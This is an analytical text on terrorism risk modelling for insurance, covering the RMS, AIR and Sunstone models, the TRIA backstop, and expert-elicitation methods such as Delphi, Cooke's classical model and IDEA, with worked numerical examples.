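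A worldwide probability is also hard for an attacker to exploit. The terrorist in Brown and Cox's example could avoid the attacks that experts ranked most likely, but this forecast doesn't specify a target or method.

For the same reason, the method is of limited use to an insurer, who needs to know the risk to particular buildings. Narrowing the data makes the estimate uncertain again. Attacks in the rich countries of the OECD made up 5.3% of the deadly attacks. For these countries, Clauset and Woodard put the historical chance of an attack as large as September 11 at 3% when the program chose the threshold, and at 23%, with an interval from 4% to 50%, when the threshold was fixed at ten deaths. Estimating the risk for a single city would require assumptions about who might attack it and how, which the method was designed to avoid.

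For the changes to cancel out, groups must also change in different directions. If many of them adopted a new technology at once, attacks could become deadlier everywhere, and the record of past attacks would not show this in advance. Clauset and Woodard put the historical chance of a chemical or biological attack as deadly as September 11 at 2%, because such attacks have been rare at every size. If these weapons became much easier to make, the estimate would stay at 2% until people had used them often enough to change the data.

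## The RMS terrorism model: game theory and the limits set by policing

RMS released its first terrorism model in September 2002 to estimate the risk to particular buildings. Insurance Journal reported that it covered about 1,500 American targets and 16 types of attack. The model's architect, the mathematician Gordon Woo, started from what al-Qaeda wanted, then asked which attacks the group would find worthwhile and which the authorities would probably stop.

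The September 11 attacks created demand for such a model. They caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, the largest insured loss up to that time, according to RMS's *Terrorism Risk in the Post-9/11 Era* (2011). Claims arose at once under property, workers' compensation, life, aviation and liability policies. American insurers had typically covered terrorism in commercial policies without charging for it. After the attacks, many insurers excluded terrorism, banks began to require cover for it, and construction projects stopped. In November 2002 Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA), which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to businesses and commits the government to pay part of the largest losses.

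### How attackers choose a target

Woo assumes that attackers want the greatest loss for their effort and follow the path of least resistance, so they switch from well-protected targets to easier ones. *A Terrorism Risk Analyst's Perspective on TRIA* (Woo, 2005) gives the example of the Istanbul bombings of November 2003. The terrorists scouted the American diplomatic mission, which had moved to a fortified site, but bombed the British consulate and the offices of the bank HSBC.

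For an insurer, where attacks move matters as much as how many move. In 2005 Woo expected better security at commercial buildings to push attacks towards public transport, which would lower insured losses. By 2011 RMS was describing a shift from government buildings to hotels and other businesses, which would raise insured losses.

To quantify this, Woo had experts sort cities into tiers and targets into classes, such as skyscrapers, bridges and nuclear plants, by their appeal to al-Qaeda in *Quantitative Terrorism Risk Assessment* (2002). He assumed that each step down a ranking divides a target's value to the attackers by a constant factor. The idea comes from Fechner's law in psychology, which holds that equal steps in perception correspond to equal ratios in the stimulus.

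The most valuable targets also tend to have the most guards, and Woo used game theory to work out how the two effects balance. Attackers who always chose the most valuable target would be easy to guard against, so they do better to choose at random, with carefully set odds. The best odds leave the defender nothing to gain by moving guards from one target to another. For that to hold, this product has to be the same for every target:

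probability of attack × value to the attackers × reduction in their chance of success from one more unit of defence

Suppose a tower is worth four times as much to the attackers as a railway station. If they chose in proportion to value, they would pick the tower 80% of the time. But suppose the tower already has so much protection that an extra guard there does only an eighth as much good as at the station. The product is then equal when they pick the tower twice as often as the station, or 67% of the time. Woo assumed diminishing returns of this kind at well-defended targets, and cited Major's models of multiple barriers as an example. The result is a short formula:

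log(probability of attack) = a − b₁ × (city tier) − b₂ × (target class)

Woo compared it to the Gutenberg–Richter relation, which relates the size of earthquakes to their frequency. Only b₁ and b₂ need to be estimated, from past attacks if there are enough of them and from expert judgement otherwise.

The formula has no term for the defences at a particular target. If Chicago doubled its police force, the probability of an attack there would stay the same until an analyst changed b₁ or moved Chicago to another tier. Game theory therefore supplied a reason to spread the risk beyond the most famous buildings, but the published formula cannot calculate how many attackers a new defence would divert, or where they would go. (Whether real attackers optimise at all is a separate dispute, which came to a head over the US bioterrorism assessment.)

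### From a conditional probability to a yearly rate

LaTourrette and Willis (2007) explain in *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* that the program combines the likelihoods of different cities, target types and attack types with the overall chance of an attack. The table shows the calculation for one office tower, using invented likelihoods that, for simplicity, do not depend on one another.

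| Step | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| The attackers use a car bomb | 50% | 50% |
| They choose a city in the top of three tiers, each a third as likely as the one above | 69% | 35% |
| They choose a target in the top of three classes, each half as likely as the one above | 57% | 20% |
| They choose this tower from ten similar ones | 10% | 2% |
| Successful attacks of all kinds per year | 0.6 | 0.012 a year |

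The 2% is the probability that a successful attack, if one occurs, is a car bomb at this tower. Multiplying it by the yearly number of successful attacks gives an average of one such attack about every 84 years.

The 0.6 comes from figures that RMS published in 2011. RMS assumed that the United States would face an average of four planned "macro" attacks a year and that 80% to 90% of them would fail. At a failure rate of 85%, 0.6 a year succeed. RMS supported the range with the confession of Khalid Sheikh Mohammed, who planned September 11 and claimed seven successful attacks and 32 abandoned targets, a failure rate of 82%. A prisoner's account of his own plots is weak evidence for the failure rate, which matters because lowering the rate from 90% to 80% doubles every loss in the model.

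RMS then reduced the rate to allow for the government's reaction. Woo argued that a major attack brings tighter borders, more surveillance and more arrests, which make another success unlikely for a while. Hurricane modellers, by contrast, usually treat storms as independent. In Woo's simplest version, security alternates between relaxed and strict, and attacks succeed only when it is relaxed. At 0.6 successes a year, the average wait for a success is 20 months of relaxed security. If strict security then lasts two years, attacks succeed once every 44 months on average, or 0.27 times a year, and the tower's return period rises from 84 years to about 185.

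### What came from experts

Experts supplied much of the input to these formulas. RMS's advisers in 2002 included specialists from RAND, the defence publisher Jane's and the University of St Andrews, and the company also ran an elicitation with senior American officials. In 2005 it again used outside specialists to update its threat levels, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Increased Terrorism Risk in U.S* (2005). LaTourrette and Willis report that in 2007 experts were still setting the scenario probabilities twice a year, by judging terrorists' intentions and capabilities.

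By 2011 RMS said it based its frequency estimates on social network analysis instead of expert opinion, though it accepted that some judgement was unavoidable. Someone still had to choose the average of four plots, the upper limit of about ten and the failure rate.

LaTourrette and Willis used the model to estimate expected American losses of $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, including a monetary value for deaths and injuries. They also tested losses half and twice as large, because they could not determine the level of threat with confidence. RMS, now Moody's RMS, sponsored the RAND centre where they worked. The current version of the model also lets users raise or lower the threat level to see how much losses change.

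### Why large plots leak

The model uses network analysis to relate the number of people in a plot to its chance of being detected. Suppose each plotter independently has a 20% chance of exposing the plot. A plot with one person then escapes detection 80% of the time, a plot with two people 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), and a plot with ten people only about 11% of the time.

Woo's *Terrorism Insurance as Insurance Against the Failure of Counter-Terrorism* (2016) gives RMS's own estimates for the kind of electronic surveillance that American and British agencies carry out. These estimates follow the same rule almost exactly, with a 26% chance of exposure per plotter.

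| Plotters | Chance of escape, illustration (20% each) | Chance of escape, Woo's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 74% |
| 2 | 64% | 54% |
| 3 | 51% | 40% |
| 5 | 33% | 22% |
| 10 | 11% | 5% |

Agencies detect plots through contact chaining, in which they look at everyone who communicates with a known suspect, then at those people's contacts. Each additional plotter gives them another way to find the plot. If each plotter has a 26% chance of exposing it, a group of 19, the number of hijackers on September 11, would escape detection about 0.3% of the time. Osama bin Laden seems to have reasoned similarly, since he advised followers to use no more than ten people for a large operation against the United States.

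Woo told a congressional hearing in September 2013 that an attack with a ten-ton truck bomb would require a substantial number of helpers (House Committee on Financial Services, *The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002*, 2014). If the largest attacks need the most people, the police will stop most of them, and the exceedance curve for insured losses will fall more steeply at high losses than a power law would.

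The calculation's weak point is its assumption that each plotter's chance of exposure is independent of the others'. If half of all groups were careful, with a 5% chance of exposure per member, and half were careless, with a 47% chance, the average would still be 26% and a lone plotter would still escape 74% of the time. But a group of ten would escape 30% of the time instead of 5%, because nearly 60% of the careful groups would get through. Plotters who train together and follow the same rules probably do have similar chances of exposure. Woo points out that relatives need fewer electronic messages, as with the brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013. He also notes that terrorists used encryption more after Edward Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance, so the 26% can change as attackers learn.

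Woo counts nine attackers in the Paris attacks of November 2015, which killed 130 people. His table gives a group of nine a 7% chance of escape. He argued afterwards that only the three men who attacked the Bataclan concert hall were really visible to French intelligence, because the others had come from Belgium or Syria. If the French were tracking a quarter of their known fighters from Syria, they had about a 60% chance of catching at least one of the three. This account is plausible, but a forecaster would have needed to know beforehand how many of the nine the French could see.

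### The figures of 2013

Around 2013, RMS published *Quantifying U.S. Terrorism Risk* to inform the debate over renewing TRIA, which was due to expire at the end of 2014. RMS sold the model the paper describes, so it had a commercial interest in persuading readers that terrorism risk can be quantified.

By then the model contained more than 90,000 simulated attacks on 9,800 targets worldwide, using 35 types of attack. New York accounted for 41% of the average annual loss in the United States, Chicago for 15%, and Los Angeles, San Francisco and Washington together for another 20%. The simulated attacks included 47,000 chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks on American targets. The most expensive example in the paper, a five-kiloton nuclear explosion in Chicago, causes $530 billion in losses, when the American property and casualty insurance industry had a surplus of about $600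 billion.

RMS also reported a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of yearly losses divided by their average, of almost six. A risk that produced one fixed loss every 37 years on average, and nothing in other years, would have a coefficient of six. With losses this irregular, the average of ten years of claims would have a standard error almost twice as large as the true average, so a decade of claims could not confirm or refute the model. The coefficient also measures only how much losses would vary if the model were right, and does not include the chance that its frequencies are wrong.

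Robert Hartwig, the economist who led the Insurance Information Institute, called estimating attack frequency accurately "extraordinarily challenging, if not impossible in many circumstances", as quoted by CFO, a magazine for finance executives. Many insurers used the software mainly to calculate the loss from a two-ton or five-ton bomb near their insured buildings, which does not require an estimate of attack frequency.

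### Is terrorism a "control process"?

RMS argued that terrorism in Western countries is a "control process", in which the security services keep the number of successful attacks low and clamp down after each one. On this view, terrorism insurance covers failures of counter-terrorism, and the frequency of successful attacks stays within narrow limits. RMS also claimed that yearly losses from conventional attacks vary less than those from natural hazards.

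Court records support well the claim that police stop most plots, but the claim that one successful attack prevents another soon afterwards is less well supported. RMS's own list of British plots that evaded the police includes both the London bombings of 7 July 2005 and the attempted bombings of 21 July. The second group evaded the police two weeks after the first, while London was on high alert, and failed because its bombs did not explode properly.

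France provides a clearer counterexample. After gunmen killed staff at the magazine *Charlie Hebdo* in January 2015, Woo told Insurance Journal (2015) that it was the only successful macro attack in France since RMS began modelling terrorism in 2001. Far deadlier attacks in Paris followed ten months later. In *Comparative Risk Assessment of Terrorism and Natural Hazards* (2013), Woo had included Western Europe's security services among those that controlled the risk. After the Paris attacks, he put more weight on the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. But in 2017 Britain suffered deadly attacks at Westminster, Manchester Arena and London Bridge within eleven weeks. Each killed fewer than 50 people, so they may not count as macro attacks, but they show that a crackdown does not reliably prevent another attack within months.

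### What foiled plots can confirm

Successful attacks are too rare to test the model, so RMS used failed plots. It counted those that led to terrorism convictions and estimated how many could have succeeded, given the number of plotters and the chance of technical failure. RMS reported that the result closely matched the frequency in its model.

Counting more foiled plots does not by itself change the estimated rate of successful attacks. Suppose analysts count 30 plots in a decade, of which three got past the police. They would estimate three plots a year and a 10% chance of getting through, or 0.3 successful attacks a year. If looser rules for what counts as a plot raised the total to 60, they would estimate six plots a year and a 5% chance, which also gives 0.3, because the estimate still depends on the three that got through. Actual counts do differ this much. RMS counted about 30 major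 plots in the decade after September 11, whereas the Heritage Foundation's *60 Terrorist Plots Since 9/11* lists the Boston bombing of April 2013 as the 59th publicly known plot.

To learn more from the foiled plots, analysts need a separate estimate of how likely the police were to stop each one. RMS had Woo's estimates by plot size, but these cover only surveillance, which stops 26% of lone plotters and 46% of pairs. To reach the 80% to 90% that RMS assumed overall, informants, undercover agents and tip-offs would have to stop between 63% and 81% of the pairs that surveillance missed, and an even larger share of the lone plotters. Woo calls tip-offs random and hit-and-miss. For small plots, which are the most common, much of the assumed police success therefore depends on methods that the network theory doesn't cover.

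Undercover operations also make plots harder to count. Woo observes that they work best against lone sympathisers who lack the skill to attack without the agent's help. A conviction from such a case counts as a foiled plot, even though the person convicted might never have attacked anyone.

The match between RMS's model and the known plots is also partly built in, because RMS chose the model's average of four planned attacks a year to fit the number of those plots. RMS listed three plotters who had evaded the American authorities before the Boston bombing. Two took bombs onto aircraft and one left a car bomb in Times Square, and all three failed because their devices did not work. Faulty bombs therefore contributed, along with good policing, to the absence of losses in that decade.

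### American attacks since the forecast

Any comparison with later attacks depends on the definition of a macro attack, which RMS changed. In 2002 Woo required $1 billion in losses or 500 deaths. By 2011 RMS used $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths, 500 injuries or "massively symbolic damage". In 2016 Woo used $1 billion in losses, 50 deaths or a highly iconic target, and counted the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed three people.

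No other American terrorist attack from 2012 to 2025 clearly met the 2011 definition. The deadliest, at an Orlando nightclub in 2016, killed 49 people. The Las Vegas shooting of 2017 injured more than 500, but the FBI found no clear motive, so it is not usually classed as terrorism. RMS's 2011 figures imply 0.4 to 0.8 successful macro attacks a year before the reduction for tighter security, or about six to eleven over the fourteen years. Even at the lower rate, and with two years of strict security after each success, the chance of at most one such attack is about 6%. RMS's estimate was probably too high for this period. RMS had called it conservative. A high estimate is prudent when an insurer is checking whether it could survive a bad year, but it leads to overcharging if the insurer uses it to set prices.

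The model was better at predicting which kind of attack would succeed. A married couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino in 2015, and lone attackers carried out the Orlando shooting, the 2019 El Paso shooting, which killed 23, and the 2025 New Orleans truck attack, which killed 14. None caused a catastrophic insured loss, as Woo had predicted for attacks by one or two people. This fits his theory that large plots leak, but the pattern would be the same if few large groups had attempted attacks. Insured losses can also understate how deadly small plots are. In 2019 a lone gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, a Five Eyes country, which was enough to meet Woo's 2016 threshold.

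Congress let TRIA lapse for a few days at the start of 2015, then renewed it, and in 2019 extended it to the end of 2027. The government pays only if the Treasury certifies an attack as terrorism and insured losses from certified attacks exceed $200 million in a year. Each insurer first bears losses equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the lines of insurance the law covers. The government then pays 80% of the rest, up to an annual limit of $100 billion for the government and insurers combined. An insurer with $1 billion in such premiums and $1 billion in claims would bear the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $800 million, and the government would pay the other $640 million.

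The Treasury certified no attacks from 2002 to 2025, not even the Boston bombing, and the programme paid no claims. At the 2013 hearing, Steve Ellis of the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense complained that insurers were collecting premiums "with nary a payout". That record is compatible with either a large or a small risk. If a loss occurs once in 37 years on average, which would match RMS's coefficient of variation, there is a 53% chance that none occurs in the 23 years from 2003 to 2025.

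## The AIR terrorism model and the accuracy of expert panels

AIR Worldwide, a Boston modelling company now owned by the data firm Verisk, released a terrorism model in the same month as RMS. AIR relied on a panel of former counterterrorism officials, whereas RMS used game theory to spread attacks across targets. *Boston-based AIR releases terrorism risk model*, a news report on the launch, put the price at $200,000 for a large insurer and up to $50,000 for a small one.

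### How the panel built up a frequency

Churney (2006), in *Perspectives on Terrorism Modelling*, listed five panel members. Buck Revell had managed counterterrorism at the FBI, Peter Probst had worked for the CIA and the Pentagon, and Ed Badolato had been a senior official at the Department of Energy. The other two were a terrorism analyst on loan to the Department of Homeland Security and the head of a private security firm.

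The panel considered each terrorist group separately, looking at its aims, weapons, money, skills and past targets, where it had supporters and how it reacted to security measures. Mitchell and Silke describe the procedure in *Assessing the Nature and Role of Terrorism Risk Models* (2023), drawing on AIR's technical documents. For each kind of group and weapon, members broke a plot into steps and rated each step for the resources, skill and time it would take and its chance of success. Together, the ratings gave the chance that the plot would succeed if the group tried it.

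Suppose, with invented numbers, that a truck bombing has four steps. The plotters have a 40% chance of getting enough explosive, a 50% chance of building a working bomb, an 80% chance of moving it to the city unnoticed and a 70% chance of reaching the target. Multiplying these gives an 11% chance of success. If the group tries once every two years, it succeeds about once in 18 years. Errors in the same direction compound. If the true chance at each step is a fifth lower than the panel believes, the plot succeeds less than 5% of the time, and the modelled frequency is more than twice the true one.

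The panel also estimated how each group would divide its attacks among cities, types of target and weapons. AIR called the result a threat index (Seaquist 2002, *New Developments in Modeling of Catastrophic Events*). The program then divided each share among individual buildings, giving more weight to famous "trophy" targets. Suppose 30% of the truck bombings would hit commercial buildings in New York, and the city's list contains 100 ordinary buildings and five trophies, each with 20 times the weight of an ordinary building. A truck bomb would then hit each trophy building about once in 600 years and each ordinary one about once in 12,000 years.

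The finished catalogue covers 500,000 simulated years. AIR Worldwide's 2021 brochure *The AIR Model for Terrorism* reports more than a million simulated attacks, or over two a year. The smallest bomb in the model contains a quarter of a ton of TNT, and the United States has had only a handful of attacks with bombs that large, or with aircraft, since 2001. AIR's frequency therefore looks too high, as RMS's did, unless the catalogue counts each target in a coordinated attack separately or includes many attacks that do little damage.

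The panel's judgement matters most for attacks with no precedent, because the panel can't check its estimates against past attacks. Churney gives AIR's loss estimates for several scenarios, including $12 billion for a truck bomb in New York and $778 billion for a biological attack there. The biological attack adds about $78 million to the average annual loss if the panel expects it once in 10,000 years, and $778 million if the panel expects it once in 1,000 years.

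### The Delphi method

AIR combined its experts' answers with the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed early in the Cold War to pool opinions without a meeting. In meetings, the person who talks most tends to sway the group, though there is little relation between talking and knowing, as Dalkey (1969) pointed out in *The Delphi Method*. People also feel pressure to agree. A Delphi exercise avoids both problems by keeping the experts apart:

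1. A coordinator sends every expert the same questions, and they answer separately and anonymously. Suppose five experts estimate how many truck bombings terrorists will attempt in the United States over the next decade, and answer 1, 2, 3, 5 and 20.
2. The coordinator calculates the median, which is 3, and the range of the middle half of the answers, which is 2 to 5. Everyone receives both.
3. Experts outside the middle range either revise their answers or defend them. The one who said 20 might explain that a group has been stealing explosives, and the coordinator passes this on without a name.
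4. Everyone answers again. The new answers might be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10.
5. After the last round, the coordinator takes the median, now 4, as the group's estimate.

*Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a version of the Delphi method with four questionnaires. AIR's product manager, Jack Seaquist, told Insurance Journal that the method kept AIR's experts "on their own track" while still giving them anonymous feedback (*New AIR Estimation Model Helps Insurers Price Terrorism Risk*, 2003).

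In an early exercise at RAND, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to destroy the United States. According to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. The estimates were never tested against a real attack, so the narrower range shows only that the experts came to agree. Similarly, if a panel agrees on how often terrorists will use a weapon they have never used, that agreement doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

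### From the panel's estimates to insurance prices

AIR's parent company, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), published advisory "loss costs", the part of a premium that pays for expected claims. In early 2003 it proposed terrorism loss costs derived from AIR's model. The proposal put New York, Washington, Chicago and San Francisco in the most expensive tier, four other cities in a second tier and the rest of the country in a third.

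Regulators objected at once. In January 2003, PropertyCasualty360's *Terror Price Battles Begin; D.C. Regulator Questions Data* reported that Washington's insurance commissioner, Larry Mirel, had called the figures "highly speculative". He pointed out that a department store in Washington would pay much more than one across the street in Maryland. Virginia was also in the cheapest tier, even though one of the September 11 aircraft had hit the Pentagon there.

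New York's regulator rejected increases of 150% and settled on a lower scale. Insurance Journal's *N.Y. Dept., ISO Finalize Terrorism Loss Costs* (2003) gives a loss cost of 3 cents per $100 of insured value for commercial property in Manhattan below 59th Street. For a $100 million building, that is $30,000 a year, enough to pay for its complete destruction once in about 3,300 years. The frequency implied by this loss cost therefore reflects negotiation as well as the experts' estimates.

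The insurer AIG rejected the model for a different reason. Richard Thomas, its chief American underwriter, told Hays (2003, *ISO Terror Risk Analysis Scored*) that the analysis was static while the threat was dynamic. If terrorists "perceive a target will be difficult to hit, they will move on", he said. AIR's experts did consider how groups react to security but, as in the RMS model, a new defence doesn't change the model's estimates until someone updates the inputs.

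The updates to AIR's model seem to have followed events. In 2011 AIR lowered its estimates of the frequency and severity of attacks because al-Qaeda had become less capable of large operations, according to Claims Journal's *AIR Worldwide Updates Terrorism Model for the U.S.* (2011). Chia (2016) reported in AIR's newsletter that the company raised its frequency estimate in 2016, after the rise of the Islamic State.

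AIR has claimed that experience supports the panel. In *Assessing Terrorism Risk Ten Years After 9/11*, Seaquist (2011) wrote that the weapons, targets and places the experts expected had been in "good agreement" with the previous ten years. He compared the mix of attacks, not their number, and gave no figures. He also cited an analysis of 32 terrorism cases, of which about 30% involved small arms, a method the model leaves out. The 2021 brochure makes the narrower claim that AIR checked the model's blast intensities and building damage against historical events and published research.

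### Three models with different attacks

Mitchell and Silke compared AIR's model with RMS's and with Sunstone, which belongs to the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter. The table lists the main differences they found in the technical documents.

| | AIR | RMS | Sunstone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | about 300,000 | about 7,000 | about 1.3 million |
| Area with attack probabilities | United States | seven countries | worldwide |
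| Size of bombs | 226 to 23,000 kg | 272 to 10,000 kg | under 25 to 10,000 kg |
| Shootings | no | no | yes |
| Truck ramming | no | no | yes |
| Largest nuclear bomb | 50 kilotons | 5 kilotons | 10 kilotons |
| Main source of frequencies | expert panel and past attacks | relative likelihoods of weapons, cities and target types | past attacks, with a limited expert adjustment |

The target counts exaggerate the gap between AIR and RMS. Chia explains that AIR lists 300,000 potential targets but uses about 41,000 of them in its catalogue.

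Differences in the types of attack probably matter more. AIR and RMS left out small attacks because they rarely cause catastrophic property losses, which is sensible for an insurer worried about the buildings it covers. But as a result, neither model could have forecast the attacks that Americans actually suffered. Actuarial Post's *Insurance market remains resilient as terrorism risk evolves* (2026) summarises a report from the broker Marsh that describes a shift away from attacks on property and cites the truck ramming in New Orleans as an example. Such attacks can still be expensive for insurers that cover injured workers or businesses that have to close. If attackers switch from bombs to vehicle rammings and shootings, the AIR and RMS models can show a fall in bombings but not the attacks that replace them.

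Sunstone takes its frequencies mainly from the Global Terrorism Database and gives recent attacks more weight. An attack has a weight of 0.65 if it happened in the past five years, 0.25 if it is five to ten years old, 0.08 if ten to 25 years old and 0.02 if older. In Mitchell and Silke's example, a region has had two small bombings of police stations, one in 2018 and one in 1990. Their weights, 0.65 and 0.02, add up to a raw frequency of 0.67.

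The model turns this raw figure into a share of all the attacks it forecasts for the region. If the raw figures for every combination of weapon and target add up to 67, small bombings of police stations make up 1% of attacks. With 200 attacks forecast for next year, two would be of this kind. Experts can then raise or lower this number by at most 20%, so the final forecast lies between 1.6 and 2.4.

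The 20% limit prevents the experts from making large corrections as well as large mistakes. Suppose a region has ten bombings a year for four years, and in the fifth a new defence leads all ten attackers to switch to shootings. Leaving aside older attacks, the weights are 26 for bombings and 6.5 for shootings, so the model forecasts that 20% of next year's attacks will be shootings. The experts can raise that only to 24%, even if they know that nobody intends to use a bomb again. AIR's panel has no such limit and could respond as soon as it noticed the switch.

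An attack method that nobody has used would have a raw frequency of zero, and adding 20% would leave it at zero, so Sunstone's modellers must set the rate of nuclear attacks in some other way. Mitchell and Silke think the formula's clearest shortcoming is that it doesn't account for foiled plots, most of which are missing from the database.

Mitchell is a vice-president at Guy Carpenter, so he was comparing his employer's product with its competitors. The article does criticise Sunstone, calling its approach to probabilities "simplistic and somewhat arbitrary" and its damage calculations the least advanced of the three. According to the article, the models produce significantly different losses, but Mitchell and Silke had not yet run them on the same set of insured buildings, so the size of the difference remains unknown.

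### Tests of Delphi groups

All three models use expert judgement somewhere, and AIR's model uses it to estimate nearly every frequency. Whether that is a weakness depends on how accurate expert panels are. Dalkey tested the Delphi method in 1968 by asking participants, mostly university students, almanac questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965.

In one experiment, ten graduate students worked in two groups of five. For each of 20 questions, one group discussed the answer and the other used Delphi. The Delphi median was more accurate on 13 questions and the discussion group's answer on seven. If the two methods were equally accurate, Delphi would do at least that well about 13% of the time by chance, and Dalkey acknowledged that the result was not statistically significant by itself. In another experiment, with 23 people, feedback made the median more accurate on eight questions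 and less accurate on four, with no change on the other eight. The clearest result came from Campbell's study, in which students forecast 16 economic indices. Delphi groups did better on 13, and groups that used whatever method they liked did better on two.

Feedback brought the answers much closer together but made the median only slightly more accurate. Anyone who took the narrow final range as a measure of uncertainty would therefore have been overconfident.

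Dalkey also found that the median's error was larger than it would have been if people's mistakes had been unrelated. The people he asked must have shared some mistaken beliefs, and adding more people with the same beliefs does not correct the error. AIR's experts came from a few government agencies and had probably read much of the same intelligence, so their errors may well have been related too.

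### Cooke's classical model

Delphi gives a well-informed expert no more influence than a poorly informed one. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991, weights experts by their performance on test questions to which the coordinator knows the answers, or will know them later. It has no rounds of persuasion. *Quantifying uncertainty in intervention effectiveness with structured expert judgement*, which applied the model in medicine, contrasts it with methods such as Delphi that try to remove uncertainty by forcing experts to agree. (Dalkey would have disputed that description, since his procedure allowed a wide spread to remain at the end.)

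For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high number. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low number, a 50% chance of being below the middle number, and a 5% chance of being above the high number. If a well-calibrated expert answers 20 questions, about one true value should fall below the low number, nine between the low and middle numbers, nine between the middle and high numbers, and one above the high number.

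The calibration score measures how well an expert's results match that pattern. The program first calculates

2N × the sum over the four ranges of s × ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions, s is the share of true values that fell in the range and p is the share that should have. The result is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least that badly by chance, so it runs from near 0 to 1.

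The information score measures how narrow an expert's ranges are compared with a common background range. It prevents experts from scoring well by giving uselessly wide ranges. The product of the two scores determines the expert's weight. The table shows three invented experts, each with 20 test questions and an assumed information score.

| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True values in the four ranges | 2, 8, 8, 2 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 5, 4, 6, 5 |
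| Calibration score | 0.62 | 0.10 | 0.0001 |
| Information score | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Product | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.0002 |
| Weight | 80% | 20% | under 0.1% |

Expert C gave the narrowest ranges, but half of the true values fell outside them when only a tenth should have. Calibration usually affects the weights far more than information does, as it did here, because calibration scores can vary by a factor of thousands. Information scores vary much less. *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation*, an assessment of a World Health Organization panel, describes even a twofold difference in them as very noticeable.

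Suppose the experts put the chance of a truck bombing in the next five years at 10%, 20% and 60%. Switching from equal weights to the performance weights lowers the panel's estimate from 30% to 12%, which reduces an insurer's expected loss from truck bombs by 60%.

### The IDEA protocol

A third method, IDEA, is named after its four stages: investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. The experts first research the question and answer it separately. Each gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value and a best estimate, and states how confident they are that the range contains the truth. They then see one another's answers and discuss why they differ. Each makes a second, private estimate, and the coordinator combines these mathematically. Unlike in Delphi groups, the experts talk to one another directly, but they don't have to agree.

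The coordinator usually converts the ranges to the same level of confidence before combining them. Suppose an expert's best estimate is four attacks, with a range of two to six and 50% confidence. To get an 80% range, the coordinator multiplies the distance from the best estimate to each end of the range by 80/50, which gives 0.8 to 7.2.

The simplest way to combine the ranges is to average them, but this can hide disagreement. If one expert expects between zero and two attacks and another expects between eight and ten, the average is four to six, which neither believes. Pooling the experts' full probability distributions instead keeps both possibilities. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* describes the evidence on averaging as mixed and suggests that pooling may perform better. This matters to an insurer because the worst year may be one that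 only one expert expects.

IDEA has done well in tests. In *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, 76 people in eight groups forecast 14 measurable events on Australia's Great Barrier Reef. The groups' combined answers were nearly always more accurate than individuals' answers, and discussion improved both. In *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups*, five groups of five people judged whether 25 social science findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies, and they were right 84% of the time. The same article cites evidence that more confident people are no more accurate on average, so an insurer cannot identify the best expert by how confident they sound.

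### Do performance weights work?

Cooke's scores appear to measure knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical college did significantly better than their students on both scores when the questions were technical. The article also criticises the early comparisons of Cooke's weights with equal weights for strongly favouring Cooke's method. Researchers used the same test questions to set the weights and judge the results, and they judged the results by the same product of scores that the weights are meant to maximise.

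Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, addressed the first criticism with data from 33 studies. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the studies when tested on the same questions used to set the weights. They then set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights still won in 26 studies, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times.

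Panels with performance weights won because their ranges were narrower. On the new questions, their calibration score was only about 75% of that of panels with equal weights, but their information score was about twice as high, so the product of the two scores was higher. An insurer deciding how much capital to hold against a very bad year might reasonably prefer the wider ranges from equal weights, because narrow ranges can miss the years that matter most to it.

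The choice of test questions can also distort the weights. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) shows that a well-calibrated expert can get a very low score because of one anomaly that affects several questions. Suppose five of the 20 questions concern terrorism in 2014, when attacks surged, and all five true values are above the expert's upper bounds. If the other 15 answers fit the expected pattern, the four ranges contain one, seven, seven and five true values. The expert's calibration score falls from around 1 to 0.03, so the expert loses nearly all influence because of one unforeseen surge.

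### From test questions to attackers' choices

AIR used Delphi, which does not require experts to pass a test before their answers count. Even with such a test, good scores might not have predicted how well the experts would answer the questions an insurer needs answered. An expert who knows the history of terrorism well can estimate how many bombings there were in 2010, but forecasting attacks on a newly protected building requires the different skill of judging how many attackers will switch and what they will do instead.

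There is some evidence that professionals can forecast the behaviour of foreign governments and armed groups. *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts and found them very well calibrated, though they tended to be underconfident. But these analysts could usually learn whether their forecasts were right, and they made enough forecasts for someone to check their accuracy.

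Experts on large terrorist attacks rarely get such feedback. Suppose one expert thinks a certain attack has a 2% chance of happening each year and another thinks it has a 10% chance. The second estimate implies five times the expected loss. Yet the chance of seeing no such attack in ten years is 82% if the first expert is right and 35% if the second is, so after a decade without one, both can still think they were right. They also can't easily tell why the attack didn't happen. The attackers may have given up, chosen another target or never had a plan, and the evidence that would settle the question is often secret or doesn't exist.

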